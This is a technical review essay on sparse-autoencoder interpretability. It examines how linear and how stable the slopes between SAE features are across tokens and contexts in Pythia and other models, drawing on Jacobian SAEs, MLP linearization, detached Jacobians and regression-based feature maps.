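To draw a response curve, Farnik and colleagues take the upstream activations on a real token and randomly pick one active upstream feature and one active downstream feature. They then vary the upstream feature from 0 to 5, or to its observed value plus 1 if that is larger. In 92% of cases the range is 0 to 5, which runs from complete ablation to twice the median activation of 2.5.

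Of 10,000 such curves, 88% were linear, 10% had a JumpReLU shape and 2% were neither. The paper doesn't name the model that produced these curves, although the scatter plot beside them uses the same number of samples and comes from layer 3 of Pythia-70m.

The JumpReLU class includes any function of the form a·JumpReLU(bx + c), where a, b and c are constants and the threshold can take any value. This covers plain steps and, because b can be negative, curves that start high and drop to zero as the upstream feature rises. The downstream SAE uses TopK, but TopK and JumpReLU look much alike along a single sweep, because a feature that enters the top 32 jumps from zero to roughly the score of the feature it displaces.

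Both features are active on the sampled token, so every curve includes a point where the downstream feature is on. A curve classified as linear therefore had a nearly straight raw score, and its downstream feature stayed in the top 32 for the whole sweep. A curve classified as JumpReLU was straight wherever the feature was on. Counting both classes, the active part of the curve was straight in 98% of cases, which strongly supports the many-neurons argument within one context.

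In a random selection of 12 curves from the remaining 2%, most slopes change slowly. Farnik and colleagues find that for most of these curves, the local slope still predicts the effect of a step of 1 well.

They also estimate second derivatives along the curves and plot histograms of the mean over the range, the mean absolute value and the maximum. Nearly all the values are close to zero. The estimates compare points 0.005 apart, so with the standard formula, a jump of height 1 gives an estimate of 40,000 at one point and −40,000 at the next. These cancel in the mean, so a curve with a jump can have a mean second derivative of zero, and only the other two histograms can reveal the jump. Bends in opposite directions also cancel in the mean.

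Farnik and colleagues repeated the classification across the layers of all three models, with a million samples for each setting, to see how far the result depends on the setting. They also varied the penalty, the number of features and k at layer 3 of Pythia-70m, and the penalty at layer 7 of Pythia-160m. They present these shares in charts, without a table of values, and conclude that the qualitative picture is the same across models. They single out one trend, that Jacobian SAEs have noticeably more linear curves than ordinary SAEs.

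### Subtracting 1 and comparing the change with the slope

While a sweep tests the shape of a response curve, the scatter plot tests whether the local slope predicts the change in the downstream feature. For each of 10 million active pairs at layer 15 of Pythia-410m, Farnik and colleagues computed the local slope, subtracted 1 from the upstream feature's activation and recorded the change in the downstream feature. Because the step is 1, the size of the predicted change equals the size of the slope. A pair with a correct prediction therefore falls on the diagonal when |change| is plotted against |slope|, and 97.7% of pairs did.

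Of 10,000 pairs at layer 3 of Pythia-70m, 97.5% lay on the diagonal, 2.1% formed a cluster with a slope near zero and a large change, and 0.4% were scattered outliers.

The paper gives no tolerance for "approximately equal", no rule for the boundaries of the cluster, and no numerical criterion for calling a curve linear, so its percentages are hard to compare with other results, though its code is public. For example, a pair with a slope of 0.001 and a change of 0.003 agrees to within 0.002, but the predicted change is wrong by a factor of three.

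Subtracting 1 is also a much larger step than the infinitesimal change a derivative describes. It removes 40% of a median activation, whereas ablation would remove all of it. If a feature's activation is below 1, subtracting 1 makes it negative, which never happens in practice. The paper doesn't explain how it handles these cases.

Plotting absolute values also hides the sign, so a pair whose downstream feature moved opposite to the direction the slope implies could still land on the diagonal. This matters little where the curve is straight, because the slope then determines the direction of the change, but it matters more where the slope is so close to zero that a slight bend in the curve could reverse its sign.

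### The cluster consists of curves beside their cut-off

Farnik and colleagues explain the cluster by looking at individual curves. Those in the cluster are typically JumpReLU-shaped, with the observed activation just on the active side of the jump. The slope there is tiny, but subtracting 1 from the input crosses the jump, and the downstream activation falls to zero. This is the cut-off failure from the algebra, observed in a real model. The example curves are hand-picked, so they illustrate the explanation but don't show how many of the cluster's pairs it covers.

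The two tests are roughly consistent. If 10% of curves have a jump, and the jumps are spread evenly over a range 5 units wide, a step of 1 would cross a jump in about 2% of pairs, close to the observed 2.1%. Ablating a feature from 2.5 to 0 would cross one in about 5% of pairs, so the scatter plot probably somewhat overstates how well slopes predict the effect of ablation.

Each token has up to 1,024 active pairs. If the sampled share of 2.1% holds across a whole token, about 22 of those pairs have a near-zero slope but a large change when the upstream feature falls by 1. With 32 upstream features, that is about 0.7 downstream features for each upstream feature. These figures are extrapolated from the sample and are not published counts.

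With TopK, when one feature switches off, another normally switches on in its place. The replacement was inactive on the original token, so its slope was zero by construction and its pair with the upstream feature isn't in the sample. The scatter plot therefore includes the features that switch off but not their replacements.

Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured both. The SAEs read the residual stream, the vector that passes from one block of the model to the next, so the function between them includes attention and normalisation as well as an MLP, with every other token held fixed. On five public pairs of TopK SAEs for Pythia models, setting one upstream feature to zero changed which downstream features were active in 74% to 89% of cases. The experiment differs from that of Farnik and colleagues, but the result is consistent with an average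 loss of 0.7 features for a smaller step.

Li then compared two forecasts. One applies the slopes to the downstream features that were already active and ignores the rest, as an attribution graph does. The other uses the slopes to predict the new raw score of every downstream feature, active or not, and then picks the top k again. The error is the length of the forecast's error vector divided by the length of the true vector of changes, so a forecast of no change scores 1. These are the median errors after one feature is set to zero:

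| SAEs | Slopes alone | Slopes, then a new selection |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, Pythia-70M, layers 3 and 4 | 0.739 | 0.121 |
| TopK, Pythia-160M, layers 6 and 7 | 0.774 | 0.032 |
| ReLU, Pythia-70M-deduped, layers 3 and 4 | 0.075 | 0.022 |

On the TopK pairs, slopes alone are only modestly better than predicting no change. Repeating the TopK selection removes most of the error. Li proves that the improved forecast is exact when the block is affine along the intervention, so the remaining error comes from curvature. The raw scores therefore respond almost linearly even across a whole block, and the cut-off causes most of the error. The ReLU pair supports this, since its activations have no jump and slopes alone predict them well. Small interventions support it too. When a feature keeps 90% of its activation, slopes alone have a median error of at most 0.02 on every pair.

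Applying the old cut-off to the new raw scores gives an error of 0.516 on the Pythia-70M pair, pooled over interventions of three strengths, while picking the top k again gives an error of 0.033. The old cut-off is inadequate because the correct one changes with the competing scores, as in the earlier TopK example.

An overall error above 0.7 is compatible with 97.5% of pairs agreeing, because the error measures amounts of change and the percentage counts pairs. The two figures also come from different SAEs. At layer 3 of Pythia-70m, the average size of a slope is about 0.013, so a thousand well-predicted pairs would move by about 13 in total after a step of 1. If each of the 22 cluster pairs lost a hypothetical activation of 1, they would move by 22 in total. In Li's measurements, the features that switch on or off account for 73% to 84% of the squared change whenever the active set changes.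 Those that switch on account for 33% to 39% alone.

These jumps may matter less for predicting what the model will do than for claiming that a feature would have been active. Li also wrote the forecast activations back into the model on a subject–verb agreement task and checked how well they predicted the effect on its preference for the correct verb. The forecast with a new selection had a mean error of 0.285 logits (the units from which the model computes probabilities), compared with 0.146 for slopes alone and 0.237 for assuming no change. When one feature replaces another, the decoded vector changes by more than the model's real activation does. The part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild changes in the opposite direction and cancels the excess, but the test left that part out. The jumps are thus partly a product of the SAE's selection rule. The test covered only one task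 and one pair of SAEs.

### Most of the agreement is between very small numbers

A slope of 0.4 that correctly predicts a change of 0.4 is impressive. A slope of 0.0007 next to a change of 0.0007 is much less so, and most pairs are of this kind. Farnik and colleagues averaged the absolute slope of each pair over the tokens where both features were active, using 10,000 documents from C4, a collection of web text. The averages are distributed as follows:

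| Model and layer | Median pair | Mean over pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m, layer 3 | 0.0087 | 0.0133 |
| Pythia-160m, layer 7 | 0.0045 | 0.0072 |
| Pythia-410m, layer 15 | 0.00068 | 0.0019 |

The 97.7% figure comes from layer 15 of Pythia-410m, where subtracting 1 from the upstream feature of a median pair should change the downstream feature by less than 0.001. For at least half of the pairs, predicting no change would be almost as accurate in absolute terms. Errors this small would be invisible on axes long enough to include the strongest slopes, which reach about 0.4. The percentage needs a baseline, but the paper doesn't report the obvious one, which is the share of pairs that a prediction of no change would get right under the same tolerance.

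The same goes for curvature. Suppose a curve has a constant second derivative of 0.0005, which would look like zero on most histograms. Over a sweep from 0 to 5, its slope changes by 0.0025, nearly four times the median slope. The curve is strongly bent in relative terms, but a classifier with an absolute tolerance could well classify it as linear.

I don't think this refutes the paper's main use of the result.

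The data support the claim that a near-zero slope nearly always goes with a near-zero change, which is what matters for counting missing connections. They are much weaker evidence on the reverse question, whether large changes in a downstream feature come with slopes that would predict them, which a reader of a circuit graph is more likely to ask. At layer 3 of Pythia-70m, the average slopes have a mean of 0.013 and a standard deviation of 0.015 across pairs, so at most about 3% of pairs can average above 0.1. The cluster holds 2.1% of pairs. Large changes from jumps could therefore be about as common as those from steep slopes.

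### The strongest connections

A better test would score the strong pairs separately. Farnik and colleagues don't do this, but they publish text examples for several of the strongest pairs at layer 15 of Pythia-410m, with the largest slope and activations in each example. The table uses the top example for each of four pairs. The last column is the slope times the upstream activation, calculated from the published values.

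| What the features respond to | Slope | Upstream activation | Downstream activation | Forecast loss from ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The token before "'t" in words like "didn't" | 0.399 | 19.4 | 6.18 | 7.73 |
| "There", and verbs such as "may" after it | 0.335 | 0.57 | 4.71 | 0.19 |
| Parts of German proper nouns | 0.279 | 1.12 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| "Non-" | 0.253 | 16.6 | 4.14 | 4.20 |

The forecast for the "didn't" pair is impossible, because ablation can't remove 7.73 from a feature whose activation is 6.18. A straight line with the observed slope would reach about −1.5 when the upstream feature is zero. Activations can't be negative, so the true curve must bend or hit a cut-off before that point. The maxima in one example could come from different tokens, but the forecast exceeds the downstream activation in all 12 published examples for this pair, including several that contain only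 one such contraction.

This makes sense for a pair of features that respond to the same thing. The upstream feature supplies nearly all of the downstream feature's raw score, so the downstream feature switches off without it. The "non-" pair is similar, with a forecast slightly larger than the whole downstream activation. If strong connections are often of this type, thresholds could be more common among them than the overall 10% suggests. The four pairs were chosen as illustrations, so they can't establish this, but the average over all pairs doesn't rule it out.

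A steep slope doesn't necessarily mean a large effect. The "there" pair has the second-steepest slope in the table but the smallest forecast effect. Its upstream feature is only weakly active in that example, and other features supply most of the downstream activation.

### Which pairs the percentages cover

Sampling active pairs from tokens gives frequent pairs more weight. At layer 15 of Pythia-410m, the median pair was active together 6 times in the C4 sample, while the mean was 119, so a minority of pairs supplies most of the observations. Farnik and colleagues note that TopK SAEs can encourage features that are active on a large share of tokens. If connections between such features are unusually weak or unusually linear, they would raise the percentages, and we would learn little about connections between rarer, more specific features.

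The higher share of linear response curves in Jacobian SAEs also has more than one explanation. Farnik and colleagues take it as a sign that their SAEs induce additional linearity in the MLP. But the penalty makes most slopes smaller while leaving the largest about the same. With a smaller slope, the raw score changes less over a sweep from 0 to 5, so the feature is less likely to cross its cut-off, and any bend is smaller in absolute terms. More curves would then count as linear because they are flatter. Comparing the two kinds of SAE on pairs with similar slopes would separate these explanations.

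It would also help to compare the curves with those from a model with random weights. Farnik and colleagues made this comparison for sparsity and found much sparser Jacobians in trained models than in re-initialised ones, but they report no such comparison for the shapes of the curves. The many-neurons argument doesn't depend on training, so a random MLP might well have straight curves too. If it does, straightness would be little evidence of what the model has learned.

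Both tests also change one upstream feature at a time, so neither shows whether the effects of several features add up. Li ablated several features together and predicted the result by summing each feature's separate effect on the raw scores, then selecting the top k. On SAEs that Li had trained mainly for a different experiment, the prediction error rose from 0.287 with two features to 0.458 with 16. Averaging the slopes along the path of the intervention, which takes five derivative calculations for each set of features, reduced the error to 0.0043 or less. Slopes from the starting point evidently predict large joint changes poorly, although attention and normalisation contribute to these results as well as the MLP.

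### The authors' replies, and later work

Farnik and colleagues respond to the objection that derivatives are only local by arguing that the function is approximately linear, so the slope "nearly perfectly predicts" the effect of a large change. They also cite the contrast between trained and random models as evidence that sparse slopes reflect something real. They accept that a sparse computation implies sparse slopes but not the reverse, and they invite further work on the gap. Their position is reasonable for the straight curves, but it doesn't address the pairs in the cluster, where the slope is close to zero but the effect of a large change is not.

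The claims about linearity vary in strength. The paper describes the function as "mostly linear", while *[PAPER] Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, the post that announced the paper, describes it as "almost entirely linear". The preprint's abstract includes a sentence on approximate linearity that is not in the conference version's abstract. None of these claims addresses how a pair's slope varies from token to token.

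A reader of the post pointed out that counting slopes above a fixed threshold depends on scale. If training merely shrank the MLP's output, every slope would shrink too, and the computation would wrongly appear sparser. Stretching the activations along one direction could also change a slope without meaningfully changing the computation. The authors agreed with much of this and suggested dividing by a measure that depends mainly on the largest slopes. The scatter plot has the same problem, because "near zero" and "approximately equal" depend on the units of the activations unless the error is relative.

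*SCALAR* independently tests whether the penalty leads to fewer connections that matter. It ranks the connections between two SAEs, removes the weakest first and scores how much the model's predictions change. In a four-layer model with 216,000 parameters, Jacobian SAEs scored 24.5% and 9.6% better than ordinary SAEs in the two middle layers but 14% worse in the last. They did far worse in the first layer, probably because of a badly tuned penalty, though the scores there were tiny. Over all layers the improvement was 8.5%. The score also depends on how well the SAEs rebuild the activations, so the mixed result isn't direct evidence against slopes, but it does suggest that lowering them is an unreliable way to get sparser connections.

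Neither *SCALAR* nor Li repeats the classification of response curves, and both use models with plain MLPs. The largest gap in the evidence is therefore on gated layers, which most recent language models have. Farnik and colleagues expect the extension to gated layers to be fairly easy, and the slope formula does need only modest changes, but the curves might not be as straight. Another reader of the post doubted that the method would work as well on gated models, citing evidence that transcoders perform worse on them. A sweep in one context would also miss cases where other features rescale the slope.

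## Local slopes compared across inputs

Testing whether a slope holds in other contexts requires measuring it on one input and using it on another. In 2024 a small team did this for SAE features in two very small language models, with one and two layers, in case studies of a method called MLP linearization. The work came out of a two-week sprint and covers five features. The team chose them fairly arbitrarily but reported every feature they started on, including the failures.

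### One gradient contains every slope into a feature

MLP linearization takes the raw score of a downstream feature on one token and differentiates it with respect to the whole vector entering the layer. In the notation of the slope formula, the gradient is

g = Σ uₗ φ'(zₗ) mₗ

where mₗ is the row of W₁ that feeds neuron l. The slope from an upstream feature is the dot product of g with that feature's direction, so two tokens with the same g have the same slopes from every upstream feature.

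Researchers can multiply g by any vector that might enter the layer. The team multiplied it by the embeddings of all 48,262 tokens in the vocabulary to rank the tokens by how much each should raise the feature. The ranking applies a gradient from one token to thousands of inputs where nobody has computed one, so its accuracy is an informal test of whether the gradient at one input holds at others.

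The best result came from a feature that responds to an opening bracket followed by a quotation mark, as in computer code. That token ranked first, as expected, but the Hindi character ह also ranked high. When the team ran the model on a prompt containing ह, the feature activated, though less strongly. The feature's top activating examples had given no sign that it would respond to ह.

Some predictions failed. For the same feature, the word "Illustration" ranked first among tokens that one attention head might pass on, but it had no apparent effect in a few trial prompts. In the two-layer model, a feature for the quotation mark that opens a value in a Python dictionary should have responded to the token "VERY". The team moved the MLP's input gradually from the quotation mark's embedding towards that of "VERY", and the activation rose, levelled off, then fell. The slope therefore described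 the start of the path correctly but not the end. Only the two ends of the path are real inputs, since a model never receives an embedding halfway between two tokens.

### Gradients agree where the feature is active

For the dictionary feature, the team also compared gradients directly. They computed the gradient on each of 48 inputs spread evenly over the range of the feature's raw score, then measured the cosine similarity of every pair of gradients. A cosine of 1 means two gradients point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular.

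If the upstream directions have no special relation to the gradients, the cosine is roughly the correlation between the slopes on the two tokens. The last two columns of the table use this approximation, and the last column also assumes that the slopes are normally distributed.

| Inputs compared | Mean cosine | Variance in slopes on one token explained by the other | Slopes that change sign |
|---|---|---|---|
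| Within the 24 highest-activating | 0.70 | 50% | 25% |
| Within the 24 lowest-activating | 0.31 | 10% | 40% |
| One from each group | 0.11 | 1% | 47% |

A slope measured on a token where the feature is strongly active predicts the slope on other such tokens fairly well, but it is almost useless for tokens where the feature is off. The sign changes should occur mostly among weak slopes, so strong connections will usually keep their sign more often than the table suggests.

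The similarity rose abruptly about halfway through the 48 inputs, at the point where the feature starts to activate. The ReLU cut-off can't have caused this directly, because the team ignored the ReLU and differentiated the raw score. They suggest that inputs that activate a feature lie close together, in a region where the MLP behaves similarly.

The slope formula suggests a more specific reason. A high raw score requires large outputs from neurons with positive uₗ, and a GELU neuron with a large output is on the nearly linear part of its curve, where φ' is close to 1. High-scoring tokens therefore tend to have similar φ' values for the neurons that matter most to the feature. Low scores constrain those neurons much less, because many different combinations of neuron outputs produce a low score. The case studies did not test this explanation, but it also predicts smaller slopes on inactive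 tokens, and the intervention results below are consistent with that.

The comparison covers a single feature in a two-layer model. The write-up also doesn't specify how the team treated LayerNorm here. For another feature, that choice changed some cosines by more than a factor of two.

A second measure showed moderate agreement. The gradient from one strongly activating example and the average gradient over the 100 most activating examples shared 119 of their top 200 tokens. Two random selections of 200 tokens would share about one. Still, an analyst who used only the single example would see 81 tokens that aren't on the average list.

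### Adding the same vector to different prompts

Cosines compare only directions, so they can't be used to check whether a reused slope predicts the right amount of change. To test this, the team used a feature in the one-layer model that responds to "'t" in words like "doesn't". They computed its gradient on a strongly activating example and added this vector to the MLP input on five prompts of the form "The quick brown fox ...", each with a different last word. If the slopes were the same everywhere, the feature's raw score would rise by the same amount on each prompt.

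The table also gives the cosine between each prompt's gradient and the gradient on "The quick brown fox doesn't", computed in the two ways explained in the LayerNorm discussion below.

| Last word | Raw score before | Change in raw score | Cosine, LayerNorm frozen | Cosine, LayerNorm differentiated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| testing | −1.45 | +2.89 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| test | −0.95 | +3.41 | 0.79 | 0.35 |
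| eat | −0.64 | +4.36 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| will | 1.11 | +5.05 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| dont | 2.52 | +6.11 | 0.96 | 0.82 |

The vector raised the score on all five prompts, so it is useful for steering the feature even where the feature starts well below zero. But its effect on "dont" was more than twice its effect on "testing", so using one to predict the other would give the right sign but be off by more than a factor of two.

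Direction alone doesn't account for the difference. With LayerNorm frozen, the cosine rises by a factor of 1.24 from "testing" to "dont", while the effect rises by a factor of 2.11. The rest of the increase must come from larger gradients on the activating prompts, from the function's curvature over the step (which is large, since the added vector moves the score by several units), or from LayerNorm's response to the addition. The experiment doesn't separate these causes.

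Another test, on the dictionary feature, comes closest to the feature-to-feature question. The team computed the slope from each feature of an SAE on the first MLP to the dictionary feature after the second MLP. They then added each first-layer feature's direction to the second MLP's input, one at a time, and recorded the change in the raw score. The slopes predicted the changes very well on a prompt that ends just as a dictionary value opens, where the feature is strongly active. On a prompt where "testing testing" replaces the opening quotation mark, the feature is off, and the changes were smaller and the slopes failed to predict them.

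This failure has two possible causes. If the team recomputed the slopes on the second prompt, the response curves must bend sharply there. If they reused the slopes from the activating example, as their description suggests, the slopes differ between the two prompts, as we would expect from a cosine of 0.11 between active and inactive inputs. The second explanation seems more likely, and it fits the nearly straight curves that Farnik and colleagues found within a single context.

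### The disagreement over attention

The feature for "'t" also produced the clearest conflict between a gradient and an intervention. Since "'t" is its own token, the model might detect it without using the rest of the text. Multiplying the gradient by each earlier token's contribution through attention supported this. On one example, all tokens except the start-of-text marker contributed only 0.34 in total, so attention looked irrelevant.

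The team then replaced the attention output on an activating prompt with the output from a prompt where the feature was inactive. The feature's activation changed by 1.12, more than three times the linear estimate. They concluded that linearization was misleading here and suggested that the replacement captured nonlinear effects in the MLP that the gradient misses.

That explanation is plausible, but the two numbers measure different things. The 0.34 figure leaves out the opening marker and attention's bias, and it compares attention's contribution with zero. The intervention swapped the whole attention output, using the output on another prompt as the baseline. A fair linear forecast would multiply the gradient by the difference between the two attention outputs, but the write-up doesn't report the result. Some of the gap could therefore come from the choice of baseline. Either way, anyone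 who relied only on the gradient would have left attention out of the explanation of this feature.

### What LayerNorm does to the gradient

LayerNorm stands between the residual stream, where attention and earlier layers write their outputs, and the MLP. It subtracts the vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so doubling the vector makes no difference to the result. Leaving out LayerNorm's constant factors, let v be the vector after the subtraction, |v| its length, and v̂ the vector of length 1 in the same direction. The gradient with respect to v can then take two forms:

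frozen: g/|v|

differentiated: (g − (g·v̂)v̂)/|v|

Freezing treats the length as a constant, while differentiating accounts for the way any change along v also changes the length. The two effects cancel, so the differentiated gradient has no component along v.

Either version can be the better one, as a two-dimensional example shows. Suppose v = (4, 3), which has length 5, and the raw score is the first coordinate of v/|v|, which is 0.8. One upstream component writes (4, 0) and another writes (0, 3).

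| Component removed | True change in score | Frozen forecast | Differentiated forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.29 |
| (0, 3) | +0.20 | 0 | +0.29 |

The first component supplies the whole score, and freezing exactly predicts the effect of removing it. The differentiated gradient captures little more than a third of that effect, because most of the component lies along v. The second component adds nothing to the score directly, but it makes the vector longer, which reduces the first component's contribution. Freezing misses this reduction entirely, while differentiating gets its sign right but overstates its size.

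For very small changes, the differentiated version is always correct because it is the true derivative. Ablating something large causes problems. In a one-layer model, the current token's embedding makes up much of the residual stream, so the feature's direction may overlap heavily with v, and differentiation removes that overlap. For this reason, the team recommended freezing where possible.

Their own ablations don't fully support that advice. For each of the five features, they set the token embedding and the attention output to zero in turn, on 200 of the most activating examples and on 200 spread over the range of activations, and compared the results with the gradient's predictions. For the bracket feature, the frozen and differentiated versions of the gradient both predicted the ablations well. The frozen version was better for a feature that responds to "is" in religious and political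 text, at least on the broad sample, and slightly better for the dictionary feature on its top examples. It was noticeably worse for the feature for "'t". For a feature that responds to "it is" after punctuation, the frozen version's predictions failed completely, while the differentiated version's correlated strongly with the ablations.

A gradient can be easy to read, or stable from one input to the next, and still give poor predictions. For the "it is" feature, the frozen gradient ranked "is" first among all tokens, while the differentiated gradient put mostly unintelligible tokens at the top. For the "'t" feature, the frozen gradients agreed much better across prompts, as the steering table shows, but predicted ablations less well.

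This choice arises when the upstream dictionary reads the residual stream, but not in the function that Farnik and colleagues study, because their upstream SAE reads the post-LayerNorm vector that W₁ receives.

### An exact linear map for one input at a time

The detached Jacobian freezes much more of the model than just LayerNorm. In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) writes every nonlinear step in a language model as A(x)x, where A(x) is a matrix or factor that depends on the input. In normalisation, A(x) divides by the standard deviation, and in attention it contains the weights a token gives to earlier tokens. Golden freezes every A(x) at its value for the given input and differentiates only through the remaining x, which gives one matrix for each input token. If the model's linear layers have no biases, multiplying each token's embedding by its matrix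 and adding the products gives the model's final output vector.

In a SwiGLU layer, this means freezing the gate. The slope formula for gated layers has two terms for each neuron, σ(g)q for the feature's effect on the ungated factor and σ'(g)hp for its effect on the gate. The detached Jacobian keeps only the first term, so it omits how a feature opens or closes gates for other features.

Golden reports a relative error of about 10⁻⁶ in 32-bit arithmetic and 10⁻³ in 16-bit arithmetic. A revised version, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, reports an error below 10⁻¹³ in 64-bit arithmetic on models up to Qwen 3 14B. The error falls as numerical precision increases because it consists of rounding. A(x)x with the observed A(x) is the original calculation written another way, so the reconstruction is exact by construction.

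The frozen GELU in the earlier example mispredicted a large change, and a frozen SiLU predicts even a small one poorly. At z = 1, SiLU is 0.731. Freezing the sigmoid there gives the line 0.731z, which matches SiLU at that point but has the wrong slope. At z = 1.1, SiLU is 0.825, while the frozen line gives 0.804 and the tangent at z = 1, with a slope of 0.928, gives 0.824. The frozen line's error is about 14 times the tangent's.

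Golden notes in both versions of the paper that the matrices differ for every text, so users have to recompute them each time. The revised version replaces "locally linear" with "pointwise linear" and contrasts this with piecewise linear ReLU networks, where one Jacobian can serve a whole region of inputs. It also asserts that the detached Jacobian becomes "extremely different" a short distance away, but reports no measurement of how fast it changes.

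Golden argues that the neighbourhood of an input hardly matters, because the inputs are embeddings of actual tokens and the model never receives anything between them. This is reasonable for whole texts, but it doesn't apply to SAE features, whose activations vary continuously, or to ablation, which moves a feature from its observed value to zero.

The revised paper uses a detached Jacobian on a second text in a small steering experiment. Golden computes the matrices up to an intermediate layer for "The Golden Gate", applies them to the embeddings of an unrelated prompt, and mixes the result into that prompt's own activations. In three published examples, each from a different model, the continuation then mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. *Equivalent Linear Mappings* takes this as evidence that the matrices capture meaning. But the steering works only because the matrices from the first text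 do not describe the model's computation on the second. If they did, multiplying them by the second text's embeddings would return its normal activations, and mixing these in would change nothing.

### How much one pair's slope varies

Farnik and colleagues measured how much a single slope varies across many tokens of real text, the quantity of most direct interest, which the case studies and the detached Jacobian leave out. They used the same C4 documents from which they took the average slopes, and again only tokens where both features were active.

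| Model and layer | Median standard deviation of a pair's slope | Median size of a pair's slope | Ratio | Median number of tokens per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m, layer 3 | 0.0022 | 0.0087 | 25% | 3 |
| Pythia-160m, layer 7 | 0.0011 | 0.0045 | 25% | 2 |
| Pythia-410m, layer 15 | 0.00026 | 0.00068 | 38% | 6 |

A typical slope thus seems to vary by 25% to 40% of its size, so a slope measured on one token gives the right order of magnitude for the next but does not describe the connection precisely.

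The ratio is rough, partly because it uses the median spread and the median slope, which may come from different pairs. Half of the pairs in Pythia-160m also occurred on at most two tokens. If the values are normally distributed, a standard deviation computed from two observations is too low by a fifth or more on average. The few tokens for a rare pair may also come from one document and so have similar contexts. The spread would probably be larger in all three models if every pair had hundreds of independent observations.

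Another calculation from the published means and standard deviations uses squared slopes, which gives more weight to the strong pairs. The average squared slope, with each pair counted equally, has one part due to the pairs' mean slopes and another due to variation between tokens. The means account for 89% of the total in the two smaller models and 82% in Pythia-410m. These shares are also the expected similarity between the slopes on two randomly chosen tokens, so they are roughly comparable with the cosine of 0.70 for the dictionary feature.

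The Pythia slopes look steadier, but the comparison favors them for three reasons. The small number of observations per pair inflates the share due to the means. The function excludes LayerNorm. The statistics include only tokens where the downstream feature is active, which is where the case studies found good agreement. They omit slopes of the raw score on inactive tokens, where the dictionary feature's gradients pointed in quite different directions.

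Some slopes also change sign, so an upstream feature raises the downstream feature on some tokens and lowers it on others. If no slopes changed sign, the standard deviation of a pair's slope would equal the standard deviation of its absolute value. In Pythia-70m, the median standard deviation is 0.0022 for the slope and 0.0018 for its absolute value. The gaps are similar in the other two models.

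A few examples suggest that the strongest connections have much steadier slopes across inputs. For the pair that responds to "there", the six examples with the highest slopes all have a slope between 0.333 and 0.335, although the upstream feature's highest activation ranges from 0.53 to 7.6. Farnik and colleagues ranked these examples by slope, so tokens with lower slopes wouldn't appear among them. Still, the examples fit the algebraic prediction that slopes vary less for strong connections than for weak ones.

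### Jacobians over longer stretches of larger models

In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) examined how stable Jacobians are across prompts in four open language models. The Jacobian lens, a tool from Anthropic, averages a model's Jacobians over many prompts and uses the average to translate activations into words. They computed Jacobians from the middle of each model to its last layer, using prompts that included encyclopedia articles, Python code, mathematics and news. For each Jacobian, they computed the 100 largest singular values, which measure how strongly it amplifies different input directions. In all four models, the average Jacobian's singular values were distinct from those of the individual Jacobians.

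The average of many gradients can differ from the individual gradients even when they agree fairly well. If the gradients have length 1 and pairwise cosines of 0.70, their average has a length of about 0.84. If the cosines are 0.11, the length is about 0.33. The separation that Ostrow and colleagues plot therefore shows that Jacobians differ between contexts, but not which directions are unstable.

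They define the context coherence of an input direction as the length of the average response to a small push along that direction, divided by the average length of the responses in individual contexts. They first average each context's response over later token positions. The coherence is 1 if every context gives the same response, and 0 if half of the contexts give one response and the other half give its opposite. They offer "today is opposite day" as an example of an instruction that could reverse how a model processes the text after it.

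The four models' Jacobians pass through half of the layers, including attention and normalisation, so their variation can't be attributed to the MLPs. But coherence can also be measured for a single slope between two features, as the size of the average slope divided by the average size of the slope. It is about 0.98 for Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m and 0.95 for Pythia-410m when all pairs in Farnik and colleagues' figures are pooled, using root mean squares for the two averages. Sign changes must therefore be rare or small among the larger slopes, at least on tokens where both features are active. Pairs seen only once automatically score 1, which raises these values. A slope that ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 without changing sign would also score 1, so a coherence of 1 doesn't mean that the slope is constant.

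## Linear maps fitted over many inputs

A researcher can use ordinary regression to fit one set of weights to many tokens at once, rather than measuring a slope on one token and assuming it holds on others. The researcher records the upstream activations x and downstream activations y on a large body of text, then finds the matrix W that minimizes the average squared error between Wx and y. Like a Jacobian, W has one number for each pair of features, but each number reflects the whole dataset. To see what the linear map misses, the researcher fits a more flexible function to the same data and compares the errors.

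### Four functions between two dictionaries

Riggs, Mitchell and Kaufman (2023), in *Finding Sparse Linear Connections between Features in LLMs*, made this comparison on five layers of Pythia-70m. Their upstream SAE reads the residual stream before the MLP, and their downstream SAE reads the MLP's output. They trained four functions to predict the downstream activations:

- a linear map, y = Wx
- a linear map with a cut-off, y = ReLU(Wx)
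- a small MLP, y = W₂ReLU(W₁x)
- a small MLP with a cut-off, y = ReLU(W₂ReLU(W₁x))

In every layer the errors fell into two groups, with lower errors for the fits that had a hidden layer. An outer ReLU or a bias made little difference. The downstream features in this study end in a ReLU, so their cut-offs evidently add little to a linear fit's error when it is averaged over all tokens. TopK features, whose activations jump, might have added more.

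Riggs and colleagues then compared the linear map with the small MLP one downstream feature at a time. They took the difference between the two errors, scaled it by the size of the layer's activations, and counted a feature as linear if the result was below 0.001.

| Layer | Features counted as linear | Largest difference | Fifth-largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 0.140 | 0.013 |
| 2 | 96% | 0.337 | 0.107 |
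| 3 | 97% | 0.046 | 0.007 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.053 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 99.1% | 1.556 | 0.004 |

Most features pass, but the exceptions can be extreme. In layer 5, 99.1% of features pass, but the worst feature's difference is more than 1,500 times the cut-off and over 100 times the next largest difference. That feature alone may explain why the small MLP beat the linear map by so much in layer 5 overall.

Many of the exceptions are what the post calls outlier features. These have very high activations and typically respond to the first few tokens of a text and to its first delimiter, such as a full stop or new line. Four of the five worst features in layer 2 are outliers, as are two of the five in each of layers 1, 3 and 4. All five in layer 5 also have very high activations, though the worst doesn't look like a typical outlier.

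### What a fixed cut-off lets through

Riggs and colleagues describe the 0.001 cut-off as somewhat arbitrary. They suggest choosing it by measuring how much noise can be added to a layer's activations before the model's predictions get worse. That would tie the cut-off to the model's performance, but a single cut-off for all features would still favour some over others.

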